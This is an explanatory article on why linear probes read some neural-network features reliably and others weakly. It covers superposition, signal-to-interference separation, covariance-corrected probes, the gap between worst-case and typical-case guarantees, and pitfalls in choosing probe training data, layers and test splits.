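# Why linear probes read some features reliably and others weakly

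## What linear probes measure and what they leave out

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read one property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. Training changes only the probe's weights. If a probe can separate French sentences from English ones using only a language model's internal activity, then that activity carries information about which language a sentence is in. Probes take little compute to train and return a single score, and people tend to infer more from that score than it supports.

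Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, trained two probes on wav2vec2-base, a 12-layer speech model trained on 960 hours of recorded audiobooks. One probe identified the speaker from a short slice of audio, and the other identified the phone, the individual speech sound at that moment. The speaker probe reached 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones), and the phone probe reached 70.3%. These scores don't show that the speaker's voice shapes the model's activity more than the sounds of speech do, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. Each score also comes from the layer where that probe did best, layer 12 for speakers and layer 9 for phones. At layer 6, the phone probe reached 69.8% and the speaker probe only 45.7%. When Shen and colleagues used regression to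 predict the model's activity from the features, phonetic features contributed more than speaker identity did.

A linear probe can read a feature almost perfectly even when that feature accounts for very little of the network's activity, yet do poorly on another that the network separates well from neighbouring features. To interpret a probe's score, we need to know which properties of the network and of the probe's training data could have produced it, and what each explanation would imply about the network.

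### Activations, features and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input or token. In wav2vec2-base, it has 768 entries for each audio frame of about 25 milliseconds.

A feature is a property of the input that the activation may carry. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, for instance 1 if the text is about a cat and 0 if it isn't. A feature in this sense is a fact about inputs and exists whether or not any model represents it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) lean towards a narrower definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. That would include "cat" and "car" but exclude arbitrary mixtures of the two. The broad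 definition suits probing better because whoever trains a probe has to specify the property in advance.

A probe's accuracy can depend on how researchers define the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Researchers who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

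Many features seem to correspond to directions. In some word embeddings (vectors that represent single words), taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender were a fixed shift one could add or remove. A feature's representation vector is the vector that its presence adds to an activation. Suppose an activation has two entries, the cat feature adds (1, 0) to it, and a "happy" feature adds (1, 1). A text about a happy cat then produces (2, 1).

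A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and sums the results, and a classifier then compares the sum with a threshold. The weights form the probe vector. Using the cat feature's own representation vector, (1, 0), as the probe vector works badly, because a happy text with no cat in it has the activation (1, 1) and gives a sum of 1, the same as a cat. This false reading is interference, the part of a probe's output that comes from features other than the one it is meant to read. The weights (1, −1) work better, giving 1 for a cat, 0 for a happy text and 1 for a happy cat. Garg and colleagues use the same pair of features (the numbers here are only for convenience) to show that a probe vector and a representation vector can differ. For a clean reading, the cat probe vector has to be close to perpendicular to the happy representation vector, though the two representation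 vectors may overlap.

The −1 in that probe vector cancels the contribution of happiness. It doesn't show that a larger second entry in the activation is evidence against cats. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes the same problem in brain imaging, where a decoder can give a large weight to a recording site that carries no information about the stimulus, because that site helps cancel noise it shares with an informative one. It is therefore risky to infer a network's representation from a probe's weights, even when the probe works well.

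### More features than dimensions

Language models plausibly have to represent far more properties than they have dimensions. They might do this through superposition, which means encoding the extra features by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions and then rebuild them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

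Overlap between features is worthwhile for a network because activity is sparse, meaning that any given input activates only a few features. An overlapping feature can disturb a reading only while it is active, and features for French text or dogs, for example, are inactive in most sentences. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the tidy geometric arrangements found in toy models carry over to real networks.

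A trained network doesn't come with a list of its features. A sparse autoencoder is one attempt to recover such a list. It is a second network, trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned list of directions. Each entry is called a latent and has an encoder vector that reads its value from the activation and a decoder vector that writes it back. These roughly correspond to a probe vector and a representation vector. Lee and colleagues mention a latent in the small language model Pythia-70M that responds to words beginning with "w", and a better-known one in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. A latent only estimates a feature, and a sparse autoencoder may split one feature of the network into several latents, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

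### Four claims that hide in one word

Saying that a network "encodes" a feature can mean that the information is present in the activation, that it is linearly readable, that it is strongly encoded, or that the model uses it. People easily confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that a feature is present, which holds if some decoder, however complex, predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activation. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the retina as an example. A photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog produce different patterns of retinal activity, so the information is there. But the patterns for cats in general and dogs in general are so entangled that a linear decoder can't separate the two categories. It would still do well on new recordings of the photographs it was trained on, because it would only have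 to distinguish those particular images. A fair test therefore uses photographs of cats and dogs that were not in the training data.

A linear probe's score on new inputs measures how linearly readable a feature is. This matters because a typical layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's output, so a single neuron could pick up a linearly readable feature in one step. But a high score doesn't show that any neuron does this, or that the probe is reading the feature it was trained to identify. Shen and colleagues imagine a probe that identifies a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words almost always belong to a single category, so the probe could be detecting which word it is and inferring the category from that. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the related point that a probe can score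 highly by memorizing word identities.

A feature is strongly encoded if its presence changes the activation a lot. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that computes two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy and one hard. The last layer classifies both linearly from the same activations, but the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in those activations and the hard one about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) attributes this gap partly to the network learning hard features later. Probe accuracy is a poor measure of such differences because once two classes no longer overlap along the probe vector, moving them further apart adds almost nothing to the score.

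Whether a model uses a feature depends on what happens downstream of the activation. A language model's activations often reveal which language a text is in, but *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) warns that a feature may be easy to decode while playing no role in the output. In a small experiment on the language model Gemma-2-9B, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 12% of the latents most aligned with a truth probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Establishing that a model uses a feature requires intervening on the feature and observing what the model does.

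The only strict implication among these claims is that a linearly readable feature must be present. A probe can read a strongly encoded feature badly if other features overlap with its direction, and it can read a weakly encoded one well if little else moves the activation along the probe vector. A feature also doesn't have to be readable to be used. Shi and colleagues point out that a later layer may use a feature without ever reconstructing its value accurately.

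### Strength and distinctiveness

Encoding strength is the length of the representation vector, or how far the activation moves when the feature is present. It is easy to confuse with variance share, the fraction of the total activation variance that the feature predicts. Variance share also depends on how often the feature occurs. A feature that shifts the activation by a distance *s* on a fraction *p* of inputs contributes variance *s*²*p*(1 − *p*). If two features are equally strong, one present in half the inputs therefore contributes about 25 times as much variance as one present in 1% of them.

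Distinctiveness is how little a feature's representation vector overlaps with those of other features active in the same inputs. Elhage and colleagues measure strength and overlap separately in their toy networks. They measure a feature's strength by the length of its vector. To measure overlap, they project every other feature's vector onto that feature's direction, square the results and add them up. A total of 0 means that no other feature's vector has a component in that direction, and a total of 1 or more means that some group of other features can produce as strong a signal in that direction as the feature itself. If all the vectors have length 1, and so equal strength, a feature scores 0 in the perpendicular arrangement, 1 in an opposite pair and 1.5 in the pentagon.

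This total covers every feature the network has, but a given dataset may not contain them all. For example, heavy overlap with a feature for chess notation causes no problem in a set of film reviews with no mention of chess. So the same feature can be more distinctive in one dataset than in another.

In work on sparse autoencoders, "distinctive" can also describe a latent that fires on one narrow kind of input, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent does. Such a latent's decoder vector may still be close to another latent's, and a feature with a direction of its own may respond to something as broad as "is a question". From here on, "distinctive" describes directions that overlap little, unless the text says that it means narrow firing.

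### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Linear representation means that the network encodes features in its activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Linear accessibility means that one fixed linear map recovers the feature values from any activation to within a stated error. Elhage and colleagues treated accessibility as a benefit that comes with linear representation. Garg and colleagues distinguish the two, and show that guaranteeing a linear readout of every feature takes more dimensions than guaranteeing a nonlinear one.

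The cat and happy features satisfy both conditions. Shi and colleagues give a case that satisfies only one. Two independent, equally common features share a single dimension, where the first adds 1 to the activation and the second subtracts 1. The representation is linear because the activation is a sum of feature directions. But half of the activation's variance comes from each feature, so the best linear prediction of either feature explains exactly half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are. A nonlinear decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both occur. If each feature occurs on 1% of inputs, that decoder explains about 99% of each feature's variance.

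The same feature in the same network can get a mediocre score from a linear regression and an excellent one from a linear classifier. The ceiling of one half applies to the regression, which has to return the feature's value. A classifier on the same activation, with its threshold set at 0.5, would give no false positives for the first feature and would miss it only when the second was also present, which happens in one of every hundred appearances of the first.

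Predicting a probe's score before training, from rough estimates of the feature's strength and its overlap with other features, gives researchers something to compare the result with. They can then measure the readout on held-out data, the encoding strength from the activations, and the feature's distinctiveness from other features active in those inputs. If the measurements differ from the prediction, the cause may be a correlated feature, a nonlinear encoding or too little training data. The next step is to try the probe on inputs unlike its training data, since a score can hold on one dataset and drop sharply on another. Testing whether the model uses the feature should come last, because an intervention is hard to interpret until researchers know what the probe was reading.

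## Predicting a probe's score from strength and overlap

How well a linear probe reads a feature depends mainly on how far the feature moves the activation and how much the activation varies in that direction for other reasons. Under a few simplifying assumptions, a formula combining these two quantities predicts the probe's accuracy before training.

### What goes into a probe's output

Suppose a network represents m features linearly. Its activation h on a given input is

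h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ + ξ

where zⱼ is the value of feature j on that input, aⱼ is the feature's representation vector and ξ is noise. Noise doesn't mean that the network behaves randomly. A network can produce exactly the same activation every time it processes a sentence and still have noise in this sense, because the term covers any variation between inputs that the listed features don't account for.

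A probe for feature i multiplies the activation by its probe vector bᵢ, which gives

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + ∑ⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) + bᵢ·ξ

The signal, zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ), is the probe's response to the feature itself. The sum in the middle is the interference, with one term from each of the other features, and bᵢ·ξ is the noise that the probe picks up. Shi and colleagues split the output the same way but call the interference "cross-talk" and the noise "residual".

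Interference harms a classifier only when it varies between inputs. If every text in a dataset is in English, the English feature adds the same amount to every output, and shifting the classifier's threshold cancels it. Doubling the probe vector also makes no difference to a classifier, because it doubles the signal, the interference and the noise alike. The classifier's performance therefore depends on the size of the signal relative to the spread of the interference and noise.

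### Separation and the best probe vector

Let δ be the average activation when the feature is present minus the average when it is absent. If the feature takes the values 0 and 1 and occurs independently of all the others, δ is simply its representation vector. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activation vary together among inputs of the same class. (Σ is a matrix here, while ∑ means a sum.) With a probe vector b, the average outputs for the two classes differ by b·δ, and the outputs within a class have standard deviation √(bᵀΣb). The separation d′, pronounced "d-prime", is the ratio of the two:

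d′ = b·δ / √(bᵀΣb)

To find the b that makes d′ largest, stretch and squeeze the activation space until the within-class variation is the same in every direction. Algebraically, this means multiplying every activation by Σ^(−1/2), which turns δ into Σ^(−1/2)δ. No direction is now noisier than any other, so the best probe vector points straight from one class mean to the other. In the original coordinates, that vector is Σ⁻¹δ. Its separation is the length of the transformed shift, so

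d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

This is a standard result in signal detection theory. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) uses it to model how well an ideal observer can tell two similar colours apart.

To predict a score from d′, we also assume that the outputs in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread and that the classes are the same size. The best threshold is then halfway between the class means, d′/2 standard deviations from each, so accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Another common score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the feature gets a higher output than a randomly chosen input without it. The difference between these two outputs averages d′ standard deviations and has a spread of √2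 standard deviations, so the AUC is Φ(d′/√2).

Doubling d′ from 2 to 4 raises accuracy from 84% to 98%. Doubling it again, to 8, adds only about 2 percentage points.

If the activations are normally distributed, with the same covariance in both classes, even a nonlinear decoder can't improve on this probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the probe's output increases with the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the activation is with the feature than without it), so no other score has a higher AUC. The paper also notes that logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, would find the direction Σ⁻¹δ given unlimited data.

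*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) computed the similarity between a probe and a reference direction twice, once with Σ⁻¹δ as the reference and once with the logistic regression vector. The two sets of values had a correlation above 0.99. But according to the paper, the two directions should differ more on harder tasks, where the classes overlap more. A predicted score is also most informative on those tasks, because nearly any reasonable prediction for an easy task is close to 100%.

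### One competing feature

The simplest useful case has noise of standard deviation σ in every direction and one other feature that varies within each class. Let τ be that feature's standard deviation, and let c be the cosine of the angle between its direction and δ, so c is 0 if the two directions are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same.

Split δ into a part along the competitor's direction, with length c‖δ‖, and a part perpendicular to it, with length √(1 − c²)‖δ‖. Activations vary along the competitor's direction with variance σ² + τ², and in the perpendicular direction with variance σ² only. Because the variation in the two directions is uncorrelated, their contributions to d′² add up:

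d′² = c²‖δ‖²/(σ² + τ²) + (1 − c²)‖δ‖²/σ²

which simplifies to

d′² = (‖δ‖²/σ²) × (1 − c²τ²/(τ² + σ²))

The first factor is the feature's strength relative to the noise, and the second is the fraction of d′² that remains after the overlap. The table shows how these factors trade off in four combinations of strength and overlap. It also includes a mean-difference probe, which uses δ as the probe vector and so doesn't correct for the competitor.

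| Feature | Length of δ | Competitor | d′ | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and isolated | 4σ | no overlap | 4.00 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Strong but overlapping, best probe | 4σ | c = 0.9, τ = 10σ | 1.78 | 81% | 0.90 |
| Strong but overlapping, mean-difference probe | 4σ | c = 0.9, τ = 10σ | 0.44 | 59% | 0.62 |
| Half as strong, isolated | 2σ | no overlap | 2.00 | 84% | 0.92 |
| Weak and isolated | 0.5σ | no overlap | 0.50 | 60% | 0.64 |

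The strong but overlapping feature scores slightly lower than an isolated feature half as strong. With a mean-difference probe, it scores about as low as an isolated feature one-eighth as strong. So a score of 60% could mean that the network barely encodes the feature, or that it encodes the feature strongly but the probe vector is a poor choice.

The best probe discards most of the signal along the competitor's direction and uses the perpendicular part of δ, so the competitor's size hardly affects accuracy. Even if τ were infinite, accuracy would only fall from 81.3% to 80.8%. Correcting for moderate overlap also loses little accuracy. With c = 0.5 and τ = 10σ, the best probe is still 96% accurate, compared with 65% for the mean-difference probe.

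Without noise, overlap with a single competitor does no damage, because for any c below 1, d′ grows without limit as σ shrinks towards zero. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme example in which nearly all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction, yet linear probes recover every feature to within a small error. They add one large shared vector to all the representation vectors and choose probe vectors that are nearly perpendicular to it. Noise along the perpendicular directions would make this recovery unreliable, because the part of each vector that distinguishes its feature from the others is comparatively short.

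This kind of cancellation depends on correlations between an activation's entries. In the earlier example with cats and happiness, the probe subtracts the second entry from the first to remove happiness. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for happiness and 0.1 for the noise in each entry. The best probe then has a d′ of about 7.1. If happiness varied by the same amount in each entry but independently, the probe could not subtract it, and d′ would fall to 2.0. *Interpretation of Correlated Neural Variability from Models of Feed-Forward and Recurrent Circuits* (2017) makes this comparison for populations of neurons and counts correlations as beneficial when removing them reduces the separation.

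The correction tilts the probe vector away from the representation vector, as it did for cats. This improves classification but makes the probe vector a worse estimate of the representation vector. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) therefore proposes "mass-mean" probes for features such as the truth of a statement. These probes start from the difference between class means and apply the covariance correction only when classifying data similar to their training data.

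*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* describes a continuous family of probes between the best probe and the mean-difference probe, obtained by adding λ to each diagonal entry of Σ before inverting it. Setting λ = 0 gives the best probe, and as λ grows the probe vector turns towards δ. For the strong but overlapping feature, λ = 10σ² already lowers accuracy from 81% to 71%. Researchers often accept some loss of this kind because Σ is hard to estimate from limited data, having about 8.4 million distinct values when activations have 4,096 entries.

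Calculating d′ requires only means and covariances, but the accuracies also depend on the distributions being normal. If the competitor in the overlapping case has only two equally common values, 20σ apart, its standard deviation is still 10σ and the probe vector Σ⁻¹δ is still about 81% accurate. But the mean-difference probe, with its threshold halfway between the class means, falls from 59% accuracy to chance (50%). A nonlinear decoder could identify which value the competitor has, subtract its contribution and then read the feature with about 98% accuracy.

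### Why a small share of the variance can be enough

In the table, the probe reads the strong, isolated feature with 98% accuracy. If the feature occurs in half the inputs and the network's activations have 4,096 entries, with noise of variance σ² in each direction, the feature contributes a variance of 4σ² and the noise contributes 4,096σ². The feature therefore accounts for about 0.1% of the activation's variance, but nearly all the rest lies in directions that the probe ignores.

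The formula for one competitor extends to any pattern of variation. *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits* (2016) gives the general version for linear Fisher information, the counterpart of d′² for a stimulus that changes continuously. In terms of d′, it becomes

d′² = ‖δ‖² × ∑ₖ cos²θₖ/σₖ²

The sum is over perpendicular directions in which the variation is uncorrelated, σₖ² is the variance in direction k, and θₖ is the angle between that direction and δ. Because each term is divided by the variance, a small part of δ in a low-variance direction can contribute more to d′² than a large part in a high-variance one. For example, if 10% of the squared length of δ lies in a direction with 1/100 of the variance found elsewhere, that 10% supplies over 90% of d′².

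Total variance is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will read a feature. The 2016 paper finds that, for a broad range of limits on total noise, the most damaging noise is concentrated in the direction of the signal. Likewise, the most damaging competing feature is one that moves the activation in the same direction as the feature the probe is meant to read.

### Interference from many features

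A probe vector with d entries can be perpendicular to at most d − 1 independent directions, so it can completely cancel at most d − 1 competing features. A network in superposition has more features than that. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model Llama 3 8B as an example. Its activations have 4,096 entries, which it uses to score more than 128,000 possible tokens. When features far outnumber dimensions, the interference that a probe can't remove behaves much like noise.

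To estimate the typical size of the interference, suppose that the representation vectors all have length 1 and point in random directions, and that the probe uses its feature's own representation vector. The product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero and has a variance of 1/d. If k other features are active, each with a value of 1, each adds one such product to the score, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The variances add up to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d). *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives the same figure as an upper limit for features whose values are at most 1.

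With 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.16. A feature that shifts the activation by 1 then has a d′ of 6.4, and a probe reads it with 99.9% accuracy if there is no other noise. For a feature that shifts the activation by only 0.2, d′ is 1.28 and accuracy is 74%. The probe reads the weak feature less accurately because its signal is smaller relative to the interference, not because its direction overlaps more with those of other features.

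Other noise makes this worse. As Vompa points out, if noise and interference are independent, their variances add, so when one is higher, the other must be lower for the probe to stay as accurate. Noise with the same standard deviation as the interference would reduce the weak feature's accuracy from 74% to 67%.

Correcting by Σ⁻¹ helps a lot against a single large competing feature, but it does little here. Very many random directions spread the interference almost evenly through the space, so Σ is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and Σ⁻¹δ points in nearly the same direction as δ.

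Changing the length of the probe vector can still make a large difference to a regression's error. In the pentagon from Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, five features share two dimensions. If the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, using each feature's own vector as its probe vector gives a mean squared error of 1.5 times that variance, which is worse than ignoring the activation and guessing the average. Multiplying the same probe vectors by 2/5 reduces the error to 0.6 times the variance, the lowest that any linear regression can achieve on average in this setting. Shi and colleagues prove the general result that the ratio of the two errors equals the number of features divided by the number of dimensions. A classifier's accuracy wouldn't change, since its threshold can be rescaled with the vector.

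Regression and classification scores can differ far more than this. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with 100 active on each input, the same result implies that the best linear regressions explain about 0.4% of the features' variance on average. But a classifier for any one of these features would be about 99.9% accurate on a test set in which half the inputs contain it.

The gap arises because a typical feature occurs in only one input out of 10,000, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false reports than correct ones. Interference alone exceeds a threshold of 0.5 about 0.07% of the time. A million such probes run on a single input would correctly report nearly all of the 100 active features and falsely report about 690 others. A balanced test set for a single probe fairly tests whether the activation separates the two classes, but it hides how unreliable the probe's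 positive reports would be in ordinary text.

### Guarantees for every input and for typical inputs

The number of dimensions a network needs for linear probes to read all its features depends heavily on whether the probes must work on every possible input or only on typical ones.

Garg and colleagues study a demanding form of linear accessibility, in which linear probes must read every feature to within a set error whenever any k or fewer of the m features are active. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. In the proof, they choose the representation vectors at random and also use them as the probe vectors. With enough dimensions, no two different vectors overlap by more than the permitted error divided by k, so the total interference from k active features stays within the permitted error.

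Their lower bound is close to this, at roughly (k²/log k) × log(m/k), provided that k is small compared with m. The number of dimensions must therefore grow nearly as k², however the vectors are chosen. With too few dimensions, some probe vector must overlap appreciably with at least 2k representation vectors, and at least k of those overlaps must have the same sign. An input that activates exactly those k features will push the probe's output past the permitted error, even though the feature the probe is meant to read is absent.

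Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for classification, where a feature is either present or absent and the probe only has to put its output on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a bias to the probe's output, or applying an activation function that always increases, doesn't help.

Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough for nonlinear decoding, where k is the number of active features and m is the total number of features. The decoder searches for a sparse combination of features that would produce the whole activation, whereas a linear probe reads one feature without determining which others are active. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding, but roughly quadruples those needed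 for the linear guarantee.

Vompa keeps the linear probes but only requires their readings to be accurate with high probability, for active features fixed in advance and random representation vectors. A number of dimensions proportional to k log m is then enough, so the dependence on k is linear instead of quadratic.

Suppose there are a million features and no noise, the permitted error is 0.5, and the chance of failure is at most 1%. For 10 active features, Garg and colleagues' construction needs about 26,000 dimensions to cover every input, while Vompa's formula gives about 1,500 to cover a typical one. For 100 active features, the figures are about 2.6 million and 15,000. Since 2.6 million is more than the number of features, it would be simpler to give each feature its own dimension. The proofs show that these numbers of dimensions are sufficient, but a better construction might need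 fewer.

Vompa's 15,000 dimensions exceed the 4,096 in the earlier estimate because its guarantee covers the readings of all million features on the same input. The earlier estimate was for one probe to be 99.9% accurate, which allows a failure rate of about one in a thousand. Avoiding any failure across a million probes requires a far lower rate for each probe.

Almost every probe can still work well despite the worst case, because the inputs that cause failure are so unusual. With a million random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, activating the 100 features that overlap most with a given probe vector would produce interference of about 6, six times the signal from a feature of size 1. That is about 40 standard deviations above the average for 100 randomly chosen features. Random sampling would never find such an input, but it exists in principle, so no guarantee can hold for every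 input.

Work on signal processing drew a similar distinction years before it was applied to language models. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) explains that when the active entries of a signal are random, their combined interference is usually close to its expected value, so the average overlap between directions matters as well as the largest. *Why Gabor Frames* (2010) applies this to a structured set of directions in n dimensions, where no overlap is larger than 1/√n. Adding up the largest possible overlaps guarantees recovery only for up to about √n active entries, but a simple threshold on the projections recovers most signals with up to about n/log n. For n near 4,096, ignoring constants, these limits are about 64 and 490. The threshold result requires that no active entry differ too much in strength from the average, a condition the feature of size 0.2 fails.

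It is uncertain how far these typical-case results apply to trained networks. Vompa tested the theory in simulations with up to 24 active features, 4,096 features in total and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each setting. Where failures were rare, an estimate based on the normal distribution closely matched their frequency. But the simulations also used random directions and a random choice of active features. Vompa acknowledges that directions in real networks may not be uniformly distributed. Features in real text don't occur at random either, since a passage that mentions snow is more likely than most to mention cold. If features that tend to occur together also have overlapping directions, their interference can build up on ordinary inputs.

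### When interference helps

Interference that builds up can help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then rebuild lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The trained networks had similar directions for "Christmas" and "December". When both words appeared, December's contribution to the Christmas reading made it more accurate.

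Prieto and colleagues explain this with a simpler, purely linear network. If the features are so strongly correlated that all their variation fits into the available dimensions, the network can rebuild every feature perfectly, and the interference on each feature is exactly proportional to the feature's own value minus its average. If the squared length of a feature's representation vector is 0.1, a tenth of its reading comes from the feature itself and the rest comes from other features. Real text only approximates this condition. In the nonlinear networks they trained, the effect was most prominent when the compressed layer was narrow or when training penalized large weights.

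Constructive interference changes δ in the formula for d′. When features are correlated, δ includes the feature's own representation vector and also the vector of every other feature whose average value differs between the two classes, multiplied by that difference.

Suppose the Christmas and December vectors both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, and there is noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. If December occurs independently of Christmas, the best linear probe for Christmas is about 69% accurate. If December instead appears in 80% of the texts that mention Christmas and 10% of those that don't, accuracy rises to about 77%, even though the network encodes Christmas no more strongly. But if the cosine is −0.6 and the correlation is the same, December partly cancels the shift that Christmas produces, and accuracy falls to about 66%.

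A score that benefits from December therefore overstates how well the activation separates Christmas from everything else. Prieto and colleagues note that interference aligns less well with the signal when the correlations in new data differ from those in the training data. In a text about "Christmas in July", Vompa's example, December would not help the probe.

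## Training the probe and scoring its readout

The accuracies predicted so far assume the best possible probe vector. Researchers have to estimate that vector from a limited number of labelled examples, and their choices in doing so can change the score as much as the network's encoding does. They usually start by defining examples with and without the feature, then choose a layer and a token to read, set aside test data, fit the weights, run controls and score the probe.

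### Choosing the examples and where to read them

A probe's training examples determine which feature it measures, whatever researchers call it. Lee and colleagues point out that one study of "gender" in language models examined the shift from "king" to "queen", while another examined gender bias in sentences like one about asking a nurse a question.

Examples without the feature should resemble those with it in every other respect. If the French texts are all news reports and the English texts are all recipes, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting recipes. *The Geometry of Truth* reports that probes trained to tell probable text from improbable text also separated true statements from false ones in a dataset about Spanish translations, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. The same probes did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where the correlation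 was negative. Adding the opposite of each training statement helped truth probes generalize, probably because some features that correlate with truth in the original statements correlate with falsehood in their opposites.

To choose where in the text the probes should read, the same paper ran the language model LLaMA-2-13B on a true statement about Toronto and copied its activations, one at a time, into a run on a false statement about Chicago. The copies that most affected the model's true-or-false answer came from the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. The probes read the activations at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. At the last word, activations sometimes clustered by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

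*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines a linear probe's score for a property of a whole text as the average of the probe's outputs over all tokens. Averaging makes features that appear on only a few tokens harder to detect. If a feature is present on one token of a 100-token text, averaging divides its signal by 100 but divides noise that is independent between tokens by only 10, so d′ falls to a tenth of its value on that token.

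Researchers often train a probe on every layer and report the best score. If they choose the layer using the test data, that score is too high. Suppose a network has 32 layers, none of which carries the feature, and the test set has 200 examples. If chance accuracy is 50% and the errors at different layers are independent, the best layer would average about 57%. Choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another avoids this bias.

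Random splits cause a similar problem when several examples come from one source. Sentences from the same document share a topic and style, so a probe can do well on the test sentences by recognizing their documents. Splitting by source prevents this by keeping each document's sentences on the same side. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a language model's activations on one sentence of a nine-sentence passage and trained a probe to identify which sentence it was. Each passage produced nine examples, one for each altered sentence, and all nine stayed on the same side of the split. A sentence could still appear on both sides, so a second experiment drew its training and test sentences from separate pools.

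### Three ways to fit the weights

A mean-difference probe uses δ as its probe vector and ignores the covariance. It is the best choice only if the activations vary equally in every direction within each class, or if their variation along δ is uncorrelated with their variation perpendicular to δ.

A linear discriminant uses the direction Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance, which it assumes both classes share. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimate of Σ has no inverse. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which uses a discriminant to tell human text from model-generated text, therefore applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. This pulls the estimated covariance towards equal variation in every direction, by an amount calculated from the data.

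Logistic regression finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable, without estimating a covariance. It assumes that the log-odds of the feature rise linearly with the probe's output. If the two classes don't overlap in the training data, lengthening a weight vector that separates them always improves the fit, so no finite weights are optimal. As *The Geometry of Truth* notes, the direction then converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Regularization keeps the weights finite by adding a penalty, usually λ times the squared length of the weight vector.

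The choice between a logistic and a mean-difference probe often matters little. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two on medical questions in four models and found small differences in AUC for every style of text except notes. On notes, the mean-difference probe had a higher AUC in all four models, by an average of 0.07.

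### How many examples a probe needs

A probe can classify its training data perfectly even when the labels are meaningless. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any labelling of up to d + 1 points if they are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on a line. In a plane, for example, a straight line can separate any labelling of a triangle's three corners, but not every labelling of a square's four corners, because no line puts two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other.

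Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem gives the fraction of labellings that a hyperplane can separate for any number of points. In 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate every labelling of 4,097 points, about 98% of labellings of 8,000 points, half of labellings of 8,194 points and practically none of 9,000 points. Rubin and colleagues trained each of their main probes on 288 examples with 5,120 entries each. A linear probe can fit almost any labels on so few examples, so only accuracy on held-out data is evidence about the network.

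Held-out accuracy also depends on sample size, because errors in the estimated class means tilt the probe vector. With n examples divided equally between the classes, and noise of standard deviation σ in each of d directions, these errors add a random vector of squared length about 4dσ²/n to the estimate of δ. The separation of a mean-difference probe then falls to about

d′ / √(1 + 4d/(n d′²))

An unregularized discriminant must also estimate Σ, which multiplies its separation by a further √(1 − d/n). The table applies these approximations to two features from the previous section, with 4,096 entries in each activation. Both features shift the activation by 4σ, but the second overlaps heavily with a large competitor (c = 0.9, τ = 10σ), so the mean-difference column accounts for uneven noise in its case.

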